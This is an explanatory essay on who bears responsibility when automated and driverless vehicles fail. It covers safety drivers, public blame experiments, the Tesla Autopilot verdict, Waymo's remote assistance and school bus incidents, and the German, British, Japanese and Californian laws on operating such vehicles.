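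The final report complicates Calvert's analysis that the driver could not properly meet the demands of monitoring. That analysis fits someone whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful driving. It fits less well if the driver was watching a show, since people can choose to put a phone away. But boredom makes a phone more tempting, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have objected. Vasquez was at fault for looking away, and Uber was at fault for relying so heavily on one person's attention while doing so little to protect it.

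### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and those who profit from it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of it fell on the pilots.

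Vasquez is an imperfect example of the concept because she had several seconds to act. A clearer case would be a driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, gets half a second's warning, and is then prosecuted for failing to act on it. The concept still helps explain what happened after the Tempe crash, because someone can deserve some blame and also end up shielding others from theirs. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, although the NTSB had criticised a company and a state.

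Safety drivers can also correct a system's errors before anyone is hurt. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 26 safety drivers who had learned to brake or steer before an expected error and relied on tips from colleagues. But these workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. When a driver eventually fails to correct an error, the driver looks careless because the record of successful trips makes the system seem reliable.

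Two sets of experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the driver too. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to allocate blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car, and a secondary driver could override the primary one. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

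When only the human or only the machine erred, participants put more blame on the one that made the mistake. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that the public may therefore underreact to faulty automation, and that juries may be a poor way to set safety standards for these cars.

These stories do not show whether people blame drivers because they overestimate what drivers can do. In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked participants to assign responsibility for a crash to the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer, and to consider the driver's ability to avoid it. Participants recognised that automation had reduced this ability, yet still blamed the driver most.

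This result is troubling because it suggests that telling people that drivers are slow to take over would not be enough to change their verdicts. They may think that a driver who agreed to supervise has broken a promise, however unlikely the driver was to be able to keep it. However, the participants read only a short story, without manufacturer's documents, expert witnesses or anyone to argue the other side.

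### A jury divides the fault

In 2025, a Miami jury heard a case that involved all of these. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

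In August 2025 the federal jury found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee responsible for the rest, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

The verdict matches the experiments in that the human received the larger share of the fault, but it hardly shows an underreaction to the machine's part in the crash. One trial cannot refute a general tendency, though this one shows that a jury can find a driver badly at fault and still punish the manufacturer.

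Tesla's liability is not yet settled. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to roughly $130 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. They focused more on the size of the award than on whether McGee or Tesla caused the crash.

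### Did the driver agree to this?

Many people will feel that sympathy for the driver has gone too far. McGee chose to switch on Autopilot, and Tesla warned drivers in the Model S manual, quoted by Calvert and colleagues, to "Always drive attentively and be prepared to take immediate action." On this view, someone who accepts those terms and enjoys the convenience should also accept the responsibility. If a drunk driver is to blame for the earlier choice to drink, a distracted supervisor might likewise be to blame for the choice to engage the system.

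The comparison depends on what the person knew when they made the choice. Adults know that alcohol slows them down, but far fewer know that supervising a reliable machine does too, and some of the Tesla drivers believed that it made them more alert. Mukherjee and colleagues write that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" have misled users about what the technology can do. They also cite guidance in which the US road safety regulator acknowledges that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver, although only the Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road. They argue that many users have therefore not given informed consent.

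Better information would not solve the whole problem. Agreeing to stay awake for three days does not make someone able to do it. They may be at fault for promising, but whoever asked for the promise, knowing that people cannot keep it, and made other people's safety depend on it is also at fault. Calvert and colleagues make a similar point that people do not gain control just because someone says they should have it. They report proposals to keep drivers engaged in steering and speed control at all times, or to skip the levels of automation that require an immediate response.

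An agreement between a driver and a carmaker also cannot settle what either owes to other people. Neither Benavides Leon nor Herzberg had accepted any terms. If Tesla or Uber owed them a duty to design and run its system carefully, a driver's agreement could not cancel it.

The reply does succeed where the driver had an easy alternative. McGee could have left the phone on the floor or pulled over to look for it, and he needed no special knowledge of automation to see why he should, so he deserves blame for doing neither. A driver whose attention slips for two seconds after an hour of careful watching deserves much less blame, and one who reacts as fast as people can to a failure that came without warning deserves none.

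To apply these distinctions, a court needs to know what the driver was doing before the crash and what the carmaker did to keep the driver attentive. A company that can detect a driver looking down for several seconds but lets the system keep running is in a weak position to complain that the driver broke the terms. Lawmakers can relieve users of some liability while an ADS is driving, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does, but this does not protect the driver of a Level 2 car, who has to keep watching the road.

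## Remote staff and the companies that run fleets

A driverless taxi has no driver whose attention can lapse. Remote staff help it from screens, often in another state or country, and see only what the company's equipment sends them. Managers decide how many staff to employ, which questions they answer, and when the cars should stay off the road. Managers have to reconsider these decisions whenever the software, the fleet or the city changes.

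### One request, from the car and back

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches roadworks where a worker in the lane is waving an arm. The software detects the worker but cannot determine whether the wave means "stop" or "come through", so it halts the car and requests help.

Shi and colleagues trace the route of such a request. Equipment in the car first compresses the camera images and other sensor data, because there is too much for a wireless network to carry. Software at the control centre unpacks the data and displays it on the assistant's screens. Software may also alter the images along the way, for instance by combining several camera views into one. The assistant looks at the screens, decides and clicks on an answer. The answer travels back through similar steps, and the car's software uses it in its own calculations. A fault anywhere on this route can leave the assistant judging the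 street from a picture that no longer matches it, as in the earlier example of the frozen video.

An assistant's answer, or a remote driver's command, enters the software at one of the three stages described earlier.

| Stage | What the car's software does | What a remote person might supply | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Locates the car, identifies nearby objects and predicts where they will go | The meaning of the worker's wave | Remote assistance |
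| Planning | Chooses a manoeuvre, then a path, then a speed | Approval of a manoeuvre, or points for the car to drive through | Remote assistance |
| Acting | Steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the plan | Steering and braking commands | Remote driving |

In the roadworks example, the software uses the remote assistant's answer, "come through", at the sensing stage. It still has to plan and follow a path around the worker, so it may avoid hitting anyone even if the assistant has misread the wave. But it may be unable to check the answer, since it requested help only because it could not interpret the gesture.

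If the remote assistant's answer makes the car disregard an object it has detected, it can also take the car outside its ODD, where the car may no longer avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must then keep watching. Within the ODD, the assistant may look away after answering. German law, which calls the remote assistant a "technical supervisor", does not require constant watching either.

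Remote staff can sometimes act without a request, for example by shutting down a defective vehicle. But at Waymo, assistants respond to requests from the software and do not monitor the cars continuously, according to the company's blog post *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026). This works when the software detects uncertainty, but if it makes a mistake without detecting any, it sends no request, and the assistants may learn of the mistake only afterwards.

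### Delay, view and qualifications

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American assistance centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds and a little over three metres in 250 milliseconds.

Other companies gave figures to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven of them in February 2026. His staff published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). A dash in this table means the report gives no figure.

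| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The two jobs probably need different limits. A remote driver has to correct the steering constantly, so a third of a second matters. An assistant advising a stationary car may take several seconds to assess the scene, so the network delay is a small part of the total. The larger danger is that the street changes after the camera captures the image but before the assistant responds, perhaps because a child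 steps off the kerb.

A typical delay is also a poor guide to the worst delays. Several companies told Markey that their cars often respond to a lost or very slow connection by pulling over or otherwise reaching a minimal risk condition. Zoox added that its vehicle would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality. This design is sensible, but it protects people only if the car's sensors detect the conflict.

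Neither Waymo's post nor the senator's report specifies how much of the surroundings an assistant can see. Shi and colleagues point out that remote work may require extra cameras on the car. In the Cruise crash, for example, a clear view of the street ahead would not have helped an assistant who needed to see under the car.

Waymo checks its assistants' driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. All must hold a driving licence, but the half or so who work abroad need only one from the country where they work. This worries Markey because a foreign test may not cover American traffic rules. He is right that local knowledge matters, and a company could provide it by training and testing its staff on the rules of each city they serve. The hiring checks do not show whether Waymo does this well, and no federal standard requires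 it.

### Why companies choose advice over driving

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox have chosen remote assistance over remote driving, although remote driving would seem to give a distant person more power to help. Hans and Walter (2025) suggest two reasons for this choice in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*. An assistant's answer can replace one uncertain perception result and leave the rest of the software untouched. Assistance also demands less of hardware and networks, which matters to companies that build their own remote systems.

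Hans and Walter think these companies have paid too little attention to what the remote staff will need to do. A remote assistant can generally help only after the car has stopped, and a stopped car may obstruct traffic or create a more complicated situation. An assistant also cannot take over for several miles where lane markings are missing. A remote driver could take control before the car reached the difficult stretch and keep it moving. But remote driving depends on a stable connection, and gaps in network coverage can divide the area where it is possible into separate zones.

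Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving, and the paper's main example is a lorry that travels between depots on motorways. The case for remote driving is weaker for a taxi on city streets, where stopping is easier and a lost connection could leave a moving car without its driver. Still, Hans and Walter identify a real drawback of remote assistance. A company that chooses it has decided, usually long before any incident, that its remote staff won't be able to steer a car out of trouble.

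Some companies combine remote assistance with remote driving. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo maintains that its assistants never steer or drive, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that its Event Response Team, a specialist team in the United States that handles crashes and deals with the emergency services, can move a stopped vehicle. This counts as remote driving if the team's commands go straight to the controls, but not if they go to the planning software.

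### School buses and the December 2025 recall

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry into Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars passing a school bus that had stopped for children. NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other cases, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

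Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A new software release then changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path, while the bus was still displaying its signals. As in the Cruise crash, the cars made the wrong manoeuvre by following a reasonable norm about not obstructing others.

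| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release that introduced the behaviour |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and develop a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix ahead of the normal schedule |
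| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

To its credit, Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring and repaired the software before filing the recall. But eight weeks passed between that event and the end of the update, and the cars received at least 12 traffic citations for the behaviour in that time. The chronology includes decisions to hurry the fix and to recall the cars, but none about whether they should keep running near school buses in the meantime.

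### The question on East Oltorf Street

The problem continued after the update. The NTSB describes one later incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that require other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

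The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car's software had enough information to stop and send a relevant question to a remote assistant. It could have kept the car stopped, which would have meant a short delay with no passenger on board. Waymo says its system can reject an assistant's advice, but in this case the system acted on the answer. The NTSB has not explained why, or what confidence level the software had assigned to the signals being active before it sent the question.

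The assistant had the question and whatever images the screen displayed. The NTSB has not published those images or said how recent they were, how long the assistant looked at them, or whether "unsure" was an available answer. The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could have meant that the assistant did not recognise the bus or thought it was about to leave. The other cars driving past may have made it more believable that the bus was about to leave.

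Waymo had known for more than three months that its cars sometimes passed school buses. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district's bus-mounted cameras continued to record violations after the December recall, and that the district had documented 23 by late January. Waymo could decide the wording of the questions sent to assistants, what assistants saw, and how the car used their answers. It could have required two assistants to agree before a car passed a possible school bus, or made the car wait until the bus had moved away. It could also have suspended the service while school buses were running.

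Markey's staff asked whether the assistant lacked a US licence and whether the connection was slow. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's staff without US licences worked abroad, and a normal delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter to a stationary car. An outdated or frozen image could still have misled the assistant. Markey's staff also asked in the report why the car followed unsafe guidance, which is harder to answer from public information. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

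### Most of the incidents came after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents it reviewed happened after Waymo completed the update in November 2025. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not establish that the first recall failed.

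Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the update did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. This does not prove that the cars became worse, because the faulty software ran widely for about two months and the period after the update was much longer. The total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the rates.

The incident on East Oltorf Street suggests one possible reason. Waymo's fix was meant to stop a car from moving merely because it seemed to be blocking a bus. In January, the car moved after a human told it there was no bus with active signals. A company can repair one cause of a violation and still see the same violation arise from another. To know whether its service is safe around school buses, the company has to count violations as well as test the repair.

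*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, especially for Austin, where cameras on the buses make violations easier to catch. It is weaker evidence for cities without such cameras, and the period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

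### How many assistants are enough?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, including the Event Response Team, or about one person for every 43 cars. These staff only answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each takes to answer.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene, but Waymo's other figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, which is 34 an hour for each remote worker on duty. If every ride produced one request, each worker would have less than two minutes per request, leaving little time for careful thought. If only one ride in ten did, each would have almost 18 minutes and might become bored and slow to respond.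 Without the intervention rate, nobody outside Waymo can tell which case is closer to the truth.

An average is also a poor guide to staffing because many cars can need help at once for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked an assistant for confirmation. The outage produced so many of these requests that some answers came late.

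Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes, the software asks for help every time, and an assistant needs one minute to answer. The cars would send 9,600 requests an hour, enough to keep 160 assistants continuously busy. A company with 70 assistants would fall behind almost immediately, even if 70 were ample on an ordinary evening. Cars waiting for answers would also block junctions for everyone else.

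The company could keep extra staff on call, but most of them would have nothing to do on most days. It could program the cars to ask for help less often, which would clear the queue but remove a human check just when the streets were unusually confusing. Or it could take cars out of service once the queue passed a set length, leaving passengers to find another way home. Remote assistants can't make these choices, so someone with authority over the whole fleet has to, preferably before an outage.

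The staffing decision becomes more pressing as fleets grow. A Claims Journal headline in October 2026 cited reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At the February ratio, Waymo would need about 470 people on duty at all times. Better software might reduce that number if cars needed remote help less often, but a city-wide power failure would affect many more cars in a larger fleet.

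### When should the cars stop?

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. In an email of 24 November 2025, quoted in *Waymo school buses probe* (techyes), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. The Austin district told Reuters that Waymo had refused its request.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. He also asks whether people outside the company should help decide, and how anyone can be confident that a problem is fixed when a company says it is. He points out that Waymo had options short of a complete halt, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding buses whose positions appear in online tracking apps.

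Koopman wants companies to know whether they would discover such behaviour before a public scandal forced them to look. According to Waymo's recall notice, the company's own monitoring identified the first known event, which partly addresses this. But the notice also supports another of his concerns. If a software release can introduce dangerous behaviour around school buses, millions of safe miles on earlier releases are limited evidence that the current one is safe.

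Waymo mainly replies by citing its safety record. When it announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

This figure supports a serious argument against suspending service. If Waymo's cars were off the road, some of their passengers would travel with human drivers, who injure pedestrians more often by Waymo's count. A suspension meant to protect children could therefore cause more injuries, including to children. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so removing the Waymo car would not have stopped the others from breaking the law.

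But a general safety record is not enough to decide what to do on particular streets at particular hours, because a car can be much safer than a human overall and still be worse around school buses. Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that Waymo's cars might be about ten times worse than human drivers at this task. Collisions with children getting on or off buses are also so rare that dangerous behavior might continue for a long time without appearing in the injury figures.

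Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, which is the right kind of comparison. If Waymo published that rate and its own rate on the same roads, the school district could judge whether a halt would help. The district was asking for a halt of a few hours a day, so Waymo could have agreed and still run its fleet the rest of the time.

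California's response to incidents involving Waymo cars shows that a partial halt is practical. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, saying they posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they kept entering active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

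Similar incidents on 18 May had already come to the DMV's attention and led to restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The fact that three cars entered one closure also shows how a fleet differs from a group of human drivers. If one person misreads a line of cones, the driver behind may notice the mistake, but cars running the same software can all misread the cones in the same way.

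Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also stopped using freeways in its other markets, which the Californian order did not require. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in the state twice in 2026. Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, in effect narrowing the conditions in which they operated without withdrawing the fleet.

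Later that month, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final fix, so the cars would stay off freeways for the time being. In Austin, Waymo had kept its cars running during school hours while it worked on the software. Neither set of incidents had caused a reported injury. But unlike the school district, which could only make requests of Waymo, the California DMV could change the company's permit.

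## How the law assigns duties during operation

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could order Waymo off the freeways because state law requires a driverless service to have a permit. Legislators in several countries have gone further and specified who must do what while an automated vehicle is on the road. They did so before philosophers had agreed on a theory, and they had to deal with an old rule that every vehicle has a driver.

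### The rule that every vehicle has a driver

Two international road traffic treaties, signed in Geneva in 1949 and Vienna in 1968, require every moving vehicle to have a driver and require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith counted 133 states that had joined at least one of the treaties.

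Governments disagreed about what the rule meant for automated vehicles. Some thought that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, which would make at least some driverless vehicles illegal. Others thought it was enough for someone to choose the destination or be able to order the vehicle to stop. A third group thought the rule does not apply to automated driving at all, because the treaties' drafters never considered it.

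The treaties were hard to amend. Two thirds of the 1949 treaty's members must actively accept any change to it, and no amendment has ever succeeded. If governments had declared driverless cars illegal until the 1968 treaty changed, they would have implied that the cars were also illegal under the 1949 treaty, which has very similar wording.

Their compromise was a new Article 34 bis in the 1968 treaty, which took effect in July 2022. Under the text printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated ..." if the system complies with technical regulations and the country's own law on operation. The article has effect only in that country's territory. Smith describes the wording as deliberately ambiguous. It lets each government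 keep its earlier view on whether driverless cars were already legal or the law had to change to allow them.

Article 34 bis makes driverless cars lawful without naming anyone to take over the driver's duties, so each country has to name someone itself. Smith suggests one candidate, the companies that run automated vehicles. They keep supervising the vehicles, updating their software and maintaining their data, which combines the traditional roles of designer and operator. In that sense, he argues, the vehicles "will be driven by their companies".

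### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021. In its bill, published by the German Bundestag, the government argued that national rules were necessary because no harmonised international ones existed. The law allows Level 4 vehicles to operate only in areas that a public authority has approved. It assigns duties to the manufacturer, to the vehicle's keeper (for a driverless taxi, normally the operating company), and to a technical supervisor, who must be a person.

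The supervisor's powers are narrow. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, specify another one, or switch off the driving function, in which case the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The car must check every manoeuvre it receives and, if the manoeuvre would endanger people, stop safely instead of carrying it out. It must also send the supervisor the data needed to judge the situation, and stop if the radio connection fails.

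Under these rules, the taxi with the frozen video should have refused to move, because its own sensors had detected the man in its lane. The update that gave the assistant's answer more weight than the sensors would probably have made the car illegal in Germany. The rules would have helped less on East Oltorf Street in Austin, because a car that cannot detect whether a school bus has its signals on may also be unable to determine whether passing it is dangerous.

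A government ordinance, reproduced by the German traffic law site Verkehrslexikon, covers what happens after a car has put itself into a minimal risk condition. Before the car may continue, the supervisor must find out why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the car manually until the defect is repaired. If the stationary car endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

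This duty to investigate would not have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. German law defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on. The Cruise car was looking for such a place when it dragged the woman, and the supervisor's duty begins only once the car has stopped in one.

### Who may supervise, and what the company must provide

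The German ordinance requires supervisors to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training for the vehicle, hold a driving licence of the right class, and pass a check of their criminal and driving records. More than three penalty points disqualify them.

Supervisors may delegate work to assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these assistants at least once a year, including on important changes to the vehicle or its software, and the training ends with a practical test that simulates malfunctions. These rules come close to meeting the tracing condition of meaningful human control, because they give the people involved knowledge, practical skill and a clearly assigned duty. But someone who is trained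 only once a year can work for months without training on the current software. In Waymo's school bus case, less than three months passed between the faulty release and the completion of the update meant to fix it.

The keeper must appoint the supervisor and provide suitable rooms and computer systems. It must also check each vehicle every day, starting with a test drive, and inspect it fully every 90 days. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a fixed 90-day interval is disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. But self-diagnosis cannot find a fault that the software is unable to recognise, so there is still a case for some outside inspection.

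The authority that approves an operating area keeps some power over the service. It must withdraw its approval if nobody can reliably switch off the vehicles or approve manoeuvres any longer. It can also add conditions at any time if they are necessary for the service to keep meeting the requirements for approval. A German authority could therefore probably have ordered a halt while children were travelling to and from school, which the Austin school district could only request.

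The supervisor's job is separate from remote driving, for which the government issued another ordinance in July 2025. That ordinance took effect in December and allows a person to take control of a vehicle and steer it from a distance. The difference between advising and steering, which Shi and colleagues locate in the vehicle's software, can matter in court because German law presumes that a driver who causes damage was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but does not presume this of a technical supervisor. The stricter rule seems to fit someone who steers from a distance, since they do a driver's work.

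### Who pays in Germany

An injured person in Germany rarely needs to prove fault, because the keeper is liable for damage caused by operating the vehicle. There is an exception for force majeure, but it generally does not cover technical defects. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, lawmakers doubled the maximum compensation for personal injury to €10 million.

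The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this often fails because the insurer has limited access to the vehicle's data and struggles to prove that the software was faulty. So although German law compensates victims well, the keeper's insurer may bear the cost even when the manufacturer caused the harm.

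Germany has had a detailed law for five years, but its rules remain untested in regular service. In April 2026, no vehicle in the country held a Level 4 operating permit, although some were running under separate trial permits.

### Britain's two companies and one user

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on companies. The government may authorise a vehicle for automated use if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in specified places and circumstances, without anyone watching the road ready to intervene. The safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

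Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle keeps meeting this test. This entity will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If a vehicle travels without anyone on board who can take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. One company can hold both roles.

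The Act requires each company to have a good reputation and sound finances, and to be capable of carrying out its duties. The government may also require it to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the authorities. The individual must consent to the role, which offers some protection against a company picking a scapegoat after a crash. A nominee might have helped after the Cruise crash, when nobody at the company told officials directly about the dragging.

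If an authorised vehicle commits a single traffic offence, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The government can also suspend an authorisation temporarily while it investigates a suspicion. Under this Act, a British minister could have acted on the first school bus violation without waiting for a recall. The minister would still have to decide whether a suspension was wise, and the Act sets no number of violations that justifies one.

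Some authorised vehicles will have a person in a position to drive, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, this person cannot commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The protection does not cover other matters, such as the person's fitness and qualifications to drive, unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the person has chosen to leave. The person also loses the protection if they deliberately tamper with the car to make the system work where it is not authorised.

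These rules depend on vehicles being authorised, and the part of the Act that provides for authorisation was still not in force in June 2026. The government plans to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Before then, it has to write the detailed requirements for companies, including how much time users will get to take over driving.

### When the user becomes responsible again

The British Act defines unusually precisely when responsibility returns to a person. A car may issue a transition demand, which requires the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. Users, including those with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout the period, give another signal when it ends, and deal safely with any failure by the user to respond.

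Suppose the period is ten seconds. Under Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, the user's position would change as follows:

- If the car runs a red light after six seconds while still driving itself, the user has committed no offence.
- If the user takes the wheel after seven seconds and an offence follows from something the car did earlier, the user is protected unless their own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver.
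- If the user has not taken over after ten seconds, the protection ends, and the user may be liable as a driver.
- If the car then breaks its own duty to deal safely with the lack of response, the user is protected from an offence that results from this.

The last two rules divide responsibility sensibly. A person who ignores the demand loses legal protection, but the company cannot use that failure as an excuse if the car then stops in a dangerous place.

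Ten seconds would be enough for most people, but the slowest drivers in the takeovers described earlier needed more than twice as long. They could become liable well before they had the car under control. The Act reduces this problem by requiring a long enough period and by not treating everything the car does as the user's own act. But regulators will still have to decide whose reaction time counts as normal.

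The user-in-charge also has to prove in court that they held that role at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The car's data would normally show both, but the company is likely to hold it. A fair trial would therefore depend on the user getting access to the data.

Germany's rules for Level 3 cars are less exact. Under the German Road Traffic Act (as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe), the person who switches on the system remains the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to respond. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer hold. The car must also record when the system was active and when it requested a takeover, so that a court can check.

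Germany and Britain would treat some of the same behaviour differently. Suppose a tyre bursts on a motorway, the car issues no demand to take over, and the person in the driver's seat hears the bang but keeps reading. In Germany, the driver may be at fault for failing to react to an obvious problem. In Britain, the user-in-charge would be protected from prosecution for the way the car then drives. The German rule makes use of whatever the person notices. The British rule is clearer and leaves less room to blame people afterwards for missing something, but it gives them no legal reason to help.

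### Japan and California

Japan changed its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless services from April 2023. A company must submit an operating plan and obtain a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. It must also train its staff and appoint a supervisor, on board or remote, who checks that the system is working and responds after a stop or a crash. As in Germany, the law makes a company responsible and also requires a person in a named role. The person does not have to drive, but someone must be available to answer the police and get help to the injured.

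California's traffic tickets were written for drivers, so when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The law also lets emergency officials direct a company to keep its cars out of an area.

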